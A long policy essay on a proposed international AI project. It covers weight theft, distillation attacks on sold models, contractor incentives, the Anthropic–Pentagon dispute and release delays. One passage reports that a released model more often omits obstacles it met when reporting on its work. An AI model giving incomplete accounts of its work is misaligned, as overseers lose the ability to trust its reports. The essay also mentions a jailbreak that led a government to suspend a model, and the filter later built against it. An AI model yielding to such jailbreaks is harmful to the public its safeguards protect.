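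Even if contractors were banned from selling the model, they might still use it in their own work. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that models kept for internal use get less outside scrutiny, and that companies may invest less in safeguards for products they don't expect to release. A ban would give contractors less reason to rush a launch, but the project would need its own inspectors to find the faults that customers would otherwise report.

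## Would products on sale leak the project's capabilities?

A model on sale runs on more machines than one kept for the project's own research, and far more outsiders can query it. Rivals who want its abilities could steal the weights, train their own model on its answers, hire people who helped build it, or learn from its success that an approach is worth trying. Of these, only training on its answers depends mainly on the model being sold.

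### Stolen weights

A project that sold nothing would still have to protect its weights, because its researchers would use the model every day and keep copies on working machines. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists theft of an internally used model among the dangers that can arise before release. It also cites a finding by RAND, an American research organization, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights.

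RAND has defined five security levels, based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | The developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. Labs have spent heavily on security since then, but a joint project would be a high-priority target for rival states and would need something close to SL5.

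Serving the public would make that level harder to reach. Every data centre that runs the product needs a copy of the weights, and each one needs the same guards, vetted staff and trusted hardware. If each site had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the yearly risk would be about 2% with two research sites and 18% with 20 sites. The number of sites would matter less if they all ran the same flawed software, because one attack might work everywhere.

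Encrypting the weights, as MacAskill proposes, would protect a product less than a stored model, because the weights must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. A commercial model would have to be decrypted day and night at every site, whereas a research model could stay encrypted between experiments. Some chips partly solve this problem by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor.

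A research site can also limit how much data leaves the building. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to send them out over the network. A product that generates a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out four terabytes a day. The weights would then be only as large as six hours of normal traffic, so a simple cap on volume would no longer protect them.

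The cost depends mostly on how many chips need this protection. If the protection added 10% to the cost of computing (an invented figure), a lab with Anthropic's commitments of about $108 billion a year would pay almost $11 billion extra, while a project that kept the model on a tenth of those chips would pay about $1.1 billion. The project could save money by serving customers from a few well-guarded sites, though an outage at one site would then affect more customers. It could also sell a smaller model and keep the largest one at its research sites, so that anyone who broke into a commercial data centre could steal only the smaller one.

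### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is an ordinary technique. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger ones to offer customers something faster and cheaper. But a competitor can also distil a company's models by becoming a customer, and CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that this gets around the defences that protect weights.

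An internal-only model is barely exposed to this, because outsiders would see only the text that the project published or failed to keep secret. But anyone who can open an account can query a model on sale.

American labs said in 2026 that Chinese competitors were doing this on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through services that resell access. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

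Later accusations involved similar numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September, having found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. That month, three US security agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, in an advisory quoted by CyberScoop.

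Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. China's commerce ministry said the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the accusations are true, because the labs have a commercial interest in making them and have not published the account records behind them. In July, after US officials said Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling an Anthropic model, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

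The February figures, if correct, give DeepSeek only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges. CNAS cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, it collected 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion tokens it is thought to have used to fine-tune R1, its best-known model, on worked examples. CNAS instead compares the 6.4 billion tokens with the total for all three labs, and an even split of that total would give each lab 8 to 21 times as many.

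Sellers can make distillation harder. Anthropic said its newer safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned their accounts within two hours. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* repeats a report, based on anonymous sources, that these measures pushed the Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they found looser. If that is right, and several contractors in a joint project sold the same model, the contractor with the weakest safeguards would roughly determine how well the model was protected.

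Having several sellers would also make distillers harder to detect. CNAS explains that a distillation campaign can spread its requests across a lab and the cloud companies that resell the lab's models, so that each sees only a fragment. Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. A joint project could require contractors to report suspicious accounts to a single monitoring team, but some customers would dislike the loss of privacy.

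### How much ability does distillation transfer?

In a small experiment, *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how much a weak open model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, could gain from text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The best method raised Qwen's scores on four sets of maths-contest problems by 21 to 41 percentage points, in one case from 24% to 65%. Another method added only two to seven points in maths. Even with the best method, Qwen gained less than two points on three tests of other abilities.

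Frontier labs train far larger models that are already good at maths, so they may have less to gain from distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that labs mostly use distilled text, which is text generated by another model, to give a model a starting point. He says the big improvements come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes, and that another model's answers are a poor substitute for those attempts.

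A stronger model could still help by grading the attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this, and CNAS considers it one of the main ways to extract a model's abilities. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, doubts it makes a large difference, because grading during reinforcement learning is messy and the strongest models cost too much to use that way.

The US government also does not claim that distillation reproduces a whole model. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that outside analysts have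 neither the model nor the data. It argues indirectly that competitive companies would be unlikely to go to so much trouble if distillation did not help. That is reasonable, but a lab might go to the same trouble just to save a few months or some money.

### Staff and know-how

Selling products adds less to the risk of leaks through staff, because an employee could steal secrets even from a project with no customers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

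Selling a model requires more staff, such as engineers who adapt it for large customers, but most of them do not need to know how the project trained it. Suppose 1,000 researchers know the training methods and the product brings in another 2,000 staff. If one in ten of the new staff also needs to know the methods, the number of people who could reveal them rises by 20%.

What a leading lab's former employees know would be especially useful to a lab with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a leading lab tries ten ideas and one works, a smaller lab that hires someone who knows which one can skip the other nine experiments.

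Most of this movement is legal, since researchers may change employers and take their general skills with them. Commercialization rights might reduce it, because staff whose shares gain value from the product have a reason to stay and keep its methods secret. But the rights might also increase it if contractors with competing products tried to hire each other's best people.

### Proof that it can be done

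Rivals can learn from a successful product that a research direction works, even if they learn nothing about the details. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and hid most of its reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model. It is hard to say how much o1's example helped. DeepSeek may have started earlier, and Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to get access to American models.

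A project could hide what its models can do only by staying silent about its results. Anthropic withheld Mythos but still announced what the model could do, so competitors knew what to aim for. A joint project with nine founding governments would probably have to report results to their parliaments to justify the funding. Selling a product would reveal more detail, because rivals could test it and estimate its running cost from its price and speed.

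### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how soon an ability spreads beyond the leading labs. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

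| What the researchers compared | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2, 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, combined cyber score, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
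| Chinese models against American ones, general ability since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap on those tasks seems to have narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities or assuming that open models will soon match the large advances that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025.

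The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. Epoch AI's figures also allow an estimate of about seven months. The average gap on its index was eight points, and the frontier would take about that long to cover them at 14 points a year. This estimate can differ from the four-month one because the frontier moves in jumps.

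A short lag does not show that the followers copied. Two labs that work independently and improve at the same speed will stay four months apart if one started four months later. Both labs read the same published research, and the later one knows which results are possible. Chinese models do better on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but CNAS accepts that this may equally well be because distillation transfers those skills more easily or because the labs concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

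Models withheld from sale could provide better evidence. If followers matched Mythos, a withheld model, as quickly as they match models on open sale, distillation could hardly be the main reason they keep up. But Mythos is an imperfect test, because followers could instead distill GPT-5.5, a model with comparable hacking abilities that OpenAI began selling the same month.

### From a leak to a race

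A lead gives the project time to pause. If the project is 12 months ahead of a rival and both progress at the same speed, it could pause for a year before the rival caught up.

Now suppose that answers from the project's commercial model let the rival work 50% faster while it is behind. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, and after 16 months it is down to four months. If the project pauses then, the rival catches up in 2.7 months. Taking the product off the market during the pause would extend this to four months, unless the rival had already saved all the answers it needed. A leak of this size could therefore eliminate most of the pause time that MacAskill's project is meant to provide.

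The project's members would probably expect this and hurry to rebuild their lead. In the contest model, evenly matched rivals also spend more than unequal ones. A leak can spread beyond the first rival, because other labs can distil that rival's copy. If the rival publishes the copy's weights, they can do so freely, and nobody can recall it. AISI found that the two Chinese models' safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests.

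This mechanism has limits. A lab that only copies cannot overtake the lab it copies from, so the project might tolerate a close follower more easily than a close independent rival. Copying also shrinks the prize the labs are competing for. But these limits matter less once AI can do research. A follower with a good enough copy could use it to find improvements that the leader had missed, and MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

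### Would keeping the models off the market help?

A ban on sales by contractors would do little to prevent distillation if the project sold API access itself, as MacAskill proposes. A distiller posing as a customer could open an account with the project as easily as with a contractor. A single seller would at least see all the accounts in one place, and it would have a stronger reason to look for distillation. CNAS argues that labs want to stop distillation because they lose more from a stronger competitor than they gain from the extra sales, while cloud companies that resell many labs' models care less about any one lab's lead. A contractor that only resold the project's model would be in the cloud companies' position, because it would keep the margin on every account while the project bore most of the loss. The fees are small. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the distillers would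 have paid between $2 million and $6 million for the whole February haul.

Spies would also try to steal a model that was never sold. Hadshar and Davidson, in their Forethought note, think a single Western project would be harder to steal from than several companies, but that its importance would attract earlier and more serious attacks. They are unsure which effect is larger. A ban on sales might increase the risk of theft, because a rival that could neither buy the model nor learn from its answers would have more reason to steal the weights. Stolen weights would give the rival all of the model's abilities, not just the portion that distillation seems to transfer.

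Secrecy could also frighten rivals into working harder. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union hid its missile programme while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about it. Some American analysts expected it to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and fear of this "missile gap" helped to justify a large American build-up. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had no more than a couple of dozen launchers. A government that can use the project's model has a better idea of how far behind it is. Knowing this would sometimes calm it, but a product far ahead of anything it could build might alarm it more than a rumour would.

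The project could give some of this reassurance without selling anything, by letting foreign institutes test its models under supervision. The testers would see too few answers to train a competitive model on, but their governments would learn which abilities were achievable.

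## Would commercial work distort what contractors do for the project?

A contractor lab with the right to sell the project's models would serve both the project's members and its own customers, often with the same staff. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom show that an agent with two tasks shifts effort towards the one that pays better. Effort also shifts towards the task with results that are easier to measure, because an employer can reward only what it can observe. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect what the tests leave out.

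### A hundred engineers

Suppose a lab has 100 engineers and assigns p of them to the project and the other q to its own products. It earns A√p from the project and B√q from the products, where A and B measure how well each kind of work pays. Because of the square roots, each extra engineer adds less than the one before. The lab earns the most when shifting engineers between the two would no longer raise its total, which happens when A/(2√p) = B/(2√q), or q/p = (B/A)².

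| Product pay relative to project pay (B/A) | Engineers on the project | Engineers on products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 |

If products pay twice as much as the project, the project keeps only 20 engineers. To get back to 50, it must double its own reward. With A at $10 million, the cost of 50 engineers' work would rise from about $71 million to $141 million. The extra spending would use up some of the public money that commercialization rights are supposed to save.

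This assumes that the lab cannot hire more people. If it could hire any number of equally good engineers at a wage w, it would put (A/2w)² of them on the project regardless of how much its products earned. The project and the lab's products therefore compete most for things the lab cannot quickly buy more of, such as experienced researchers, or chips during a shortage. Refusing commercialization rights without banning outside training would not end this competition.

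Raising the project's reward for one kind of work can also draw engineers away from other work it wants. Suppose the project wants both new capabilities and safety research, but tests mostly measure only the capabilities. The lab does some safety research anyway because its staff care about it, and this motive is initially as strong as the project's reward for capabilities. When the incentive to work on products is twice as strong as either, about 17 engineers work on capabilities, 17 on safety and 67 on products. If the project then doubles its reward for capabilities, the number working on them rises to 44, but the number on safety falls to 11.

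Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cares about work that is hard to measure may do better to pay a fixed wage, restrict employees' outside work, or give easily measured tasks to someone else. A fixed fee would work for a joint project only if the contractor's staff had some other reason to do the work well.

### Where the members would lose out

A contract could specify how many engineers a lab must provide, but the lab could send its weaker ones. The US Department of Energy's standard clause on key personnel partly addresses this by listing the people essential to the work and requiring written approval before the contractor moves them elsewhere. Such a clause would keep a researcher on the project, but it could not stop her from spending her best hours thinking about her lab's commercial product, which determines the value of her shares.

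The contractor would also advise the members on which capabilities to train first. Customers pay well for models that write software, while the members might care more about models that detect deception or find security flaws in power grids. The contractor could argue that coding should come first because it speeds up all other research. This advice might be both self-interested and correct, so the members could not easily tell whether to follow it.

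Trade secrets would be even harder to oversee. Under the US rules on software, the government's rights depend on who paid for development, so a lab would gain by making its discoveries in its own time and with its own money. An engineer with a promising idea could wait to test it until she returned to private work. The lab might also withhold useful methods from the project's other contractors.

If the project reimbursed costs, a lab would profit from charging the project for commercial work. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion a year to run and the project uses 40% of it. A lab that reported 50% would gain $1 billion a year. US rules require contractors to divide shared costs according to who benefits, and government auditors check the accounts. Computing should be fairly easy to audit because machines can log each job, but records of staff time depend on what people write on their timesheets.

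The most dangerous distortion would be in safety testing. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a lab $2 billion, and that a serious fault would do $100 billion of damage, of which the lab would pay $10 billion. The lab would expect to profit as long as the chance of a fault was below 20%. If the $2 billion is the whole benefit to society, the release is worthwhile for society only if that chance is below 2%. An employee who found a 10% risk would have to tell colleagues to give up an expected profit of $1 billion.

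Boeing employees were in a similar position when they did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In a 2016 internal survey, about four in ten respondents who did such work said they had faced undue pressure. The survey suggests that people who certify their employer's products need protection from such pressure, though it does not show that pressure caused the crashes.

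### What US conflict-of-interest rules would fix

US procurement officials call such problems organizational conflicts of interest, and usually distinguish three kinds.

| Conflict | How it could arise in a joint project | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A lab writes the safety standard that its own model must meet | Bar the lab from the later contract |
| Unequal access to information | A lab sees a rival's methods while working for the project | Confidentiality agreements and separate staff |
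| Impaired objectivity | A lab decides whether a model it wants to sell is safe | Have someone else decide |

These rules have roots in the missile programmes of the 1950s. The engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge directed technical work on the US Air Force's first intercontinental missiles, and accepted a ban on making the hardware. In 1958 it merged with a manufacturer, and other contractors objected to sharing their secrets with a likely competitor. Two years later the Air Force gave much of the technical oversight to a new non-profit company, the Aerospace Corporation. Separation also worked more recently, when Northrop Grumman sold its advisory business for $1.65 billion in 2009 after Congress tightened the conflict rules for weapons programmes.

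A joint project could copy the Aerospace Corporation fairly closely by paying an organization that sells no products to test its models. The rules would help less with trade secrets, because engineers remember them. The rules would have almost no effect on which staff a lab assigns or which capabilities it wants to train first, because the drafters were worried about unfair competition and biased advice rather than divided effort.

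US agencies can also waive the rules when they think this serves the government's interest. A joint project would need its own rules, because the US ones bind only US agencies. With only a few frontier labs to choose from, it would often be tempted to waive them too.

### Contractors with one customer

A lab without commercial work could also serve the project badly, because it would have little reason to economize if its only customer reimbursed its costs. US law forbids fees that rise automatically with spending, but a lab can still ask for a larger fee by submitting a larger estimate. At a 10% fee, raising the estimate from $20 billion to $25 billion would earn it another $500 million. Commercial sales would give the members some protection, because they could compare what the lab charged them with what other customers paid.

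A dependent contractor may also find it hard to object. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in unusually cold weather. NASA officials disputed the advice and the company's managers reversed it. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission concluded that the managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

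Morton Thiokol also sold salt and chemicals, but the managers who reversed the advice ran its rocket business, which relied heavily on NASA. Outside income may therefore make a contractor more independent only if the people making the decision benefit from it. If a lab set up a separate division for the project to avoid conflicts of interest, that division might be afraid to contradict the project's members.

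### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI lab with many other customers, refused a demand from the US military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

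Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, among other things. It did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical way to enforce these written limits and could not see how the military used the model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies, not Anthropic, tested each new model before approving it. A joint project would want this kind of separation.

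In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon got worse after the military used Claude in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic raised concerns about the operation, and that media reports identified it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the court's order, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

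On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, but still refused.

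On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to agreeing a new contract.

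### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

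The federal appeals court in Washington was more willing to defer to the military, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran since shortly after the dispute came to a head.

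On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He did not think the company had bad intentions, but held that the law did not require any. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought this law required malicious intent as well.

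| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two decisions are compatible because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. The appeals court also excused the Pentagon for skipping a procedure the law required before the exclusion, reasoning that following it would have made no difference.

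On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

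Meanwhile the Pentagon kept replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said in a television interview on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

Other parts of the government were still interested in Anthropic's models. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud. Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many the participants had fixed.

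### Independent or unreliable?

One reading of the dispute is that commercial income let Anthropic refuse a dangerous demand. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.1% of the company's annualized sales, which had reached $81 billion by October. Sales were lower in February, but Amodei (2026) could still tell customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. A lab whose only customer was the Pentagon would have risked going out of business by refusing.

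Commercial income also gave the government more to threaten. Hegseth's order targeted Anthropic's business with other companies, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Judge Lin's injunction protected much of that revenue. The dispute had not deterred investors by November, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

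The opposing reading is that Anthropic made itself unreliable to elected authorities. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a government that uses AI badly, but not Anthropic's managers. The strength of this argument depends on whether the law already forbids the worst uses, which Amodei disputed.

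The two sides also describe the limits differently. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, whereas RedState says the company allowed it. The terms would have obstructed a large part of the Pentagon's ordinary work if Michael was right, but the dispute was about two narrow uses if RedState is.

The appeals court's reasoning could make refusals riskier for other contractors. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would count as a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. Anthropic has similarly warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for turning down the Pentagon, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Commercial income would make a contractor less independent if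 the government could cut off much of it in response to a refusal.

OpenAI's experience complicates both readings. It also had large commercial sales, yet it announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its contracts also bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. So the Pentagon may have been willing to accept similar limits in some form. Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a direct competitor. The practical value of such limits depends on who decides whether a use breaks them.

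Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is poor evidence that sales distort a contractor's work, because the company gave up revenue to keep its limits. Pentagon officials suspected it of seeking publicity, and a reputation for principle can attract customers and staff. Still, Anthropic could have kept the agreement and avoided the boycott by dropping those limits.

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so a contractor that refused an American demand to use the models in some way might be the other members' best protection. But if two thirds of the members had approved that use, the contractor would be overruling several elected governments.

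The members could make refusals less disruptive by holding the weights and running the models themselves, so that a contractor could withhold only its future work. They would also need someone to take over that work. When Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, the Pentagon had several to choose from. A joint project with a single contractor and a ban on outside training would have no other supplier to turn to.

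## Would delayed release or capability caps slow the race?

A joint project could let its contractors sell models but control when they sell and how capable the products are. A release delay is easier to write into a contract than a capability cap, but if it binds every contractor equally, it does little to slow the race between them.

Suppose one contractor has a product ready in January and another in March. Without a delay, the first has the market to itself for two months. If each must wait six months, they start selling in July and September, so the head start is still two months. The delay weakens the incentive to race only because revenue that arrives later is worth less.

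At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $40 billion prize that arrives six months late is worth 40/1.1^0.5, or about $38.1 billion. In the contest model, each of two labs spends a quarter of the prize on speed, so spending falls by the same proportion, about 5%. The delay would have to be more than seven years for discounting alone to halve spending. Even the 5% reduction could disappear in a growing market, because the same head start would be worth more after the delay.

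Delaying release slows the race more if the model becomes outdated in the meantime, which depends on what competitors release. If outside labs keep selling better models and the contractors' models lose half their value during a six-month delay, the prize and the spending on speed also fall by half.

| | Prize | Each of two contractors spends |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | $40bn | $10bn |
| Six-month wait, discounted at 10% a year | $38.1bn | $9.5bn |
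| The same, in a market growing by 20% a year | $41.8bn | $10.4bn |
| Six-month wait while outside labs keep releasing (before discounting) | $20bn | $5bn |

In the last case, though, the outside labs take the customers. Suppose one contractor races one outside lab. The contractor must wait, so it expects $20 billion from winning, while the outside lab expects the full $40 billion. The contractor spends $4.4 billion and the outside lab $8.9 billion. Together they spend a third less than if neither had to wait. But by slowing the developer they oversee, the members would have given the outside lab a two-in-three chance of winning.

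The effect also depends on when the wait begins. If it begins when the project first uses a shared model, every contractor can start selling on the same day, and a slower one can use the six months to catch up. Finishing two months early would then give a contractor no head start on sales. But the contractors would still compete to have the best product on that day, and they would have six months to improve it.

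### What to do with six months

Delaying a release can make it safer even if the delay doesn't slow the race. With a six-month delay, testers could study a model for that time before the public, or anyone trying to distill it, could use it. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or about seven points in six months, which is almost as large as the recent gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones.

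iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei originally planned a wide release of Mythos for February 2026 but delayed it four months to build safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, on 9 June. The US government suspended it three days later over a jailbreak, so the safeguards built during the delay had not satisfied the government. By 1 July, a new classifier (an automatic filter) blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

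Companies and public services could also use a delay to repair their systems, if some of them got the model early. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped write working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. Outsiders have verified little of this so far. But if the numbers are roughly right, the maintainers need time to check hundreds of repairs, and users need more time to install them.

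A lab that chooses its own delay can also end it when a competitor releases something. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because of how the model reported its work to users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market listing. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says the new model more often omits obstacles it met when reporting on its work, and that OpenAI is still investigating why. The timing may have been a coincidence, but OpenAI released the model before fully solving a problem similar to the one that helped stop the previous version.

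The members of a joint project could instead vote on when to release each model. Forethought's draft treaty sets no fixed wait, but it requires two thirds of the votes before the project can deploy a model. Voting would let the members respond to test results, though a contractor would have good reason to lobby for an early vote when a competitor was about to launch. A fixed minimum wait would make such lobbying less useful, and the members could still extend it if the tests went badly.

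### A weaker model or stricter safeguards?

A contractor can cap capabilities by selling a weaker model, one that is smaller or trained less, or by selling the full model with safeguards that block some requests. Jailbreaking the weaker model or stealing its weights can't bring out an ability it never had. Safeguards are more selective, however, and the contractor can loosen them for customers it trusts without training another model.

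In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly used safeguards rather than delayed release or capability caps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, as two configurations of the same model. Anyone could use Fable. Mythos had looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so only vetted people and organizations could access it directly. Anthropic replaced both with version 5.2 on 9 November.

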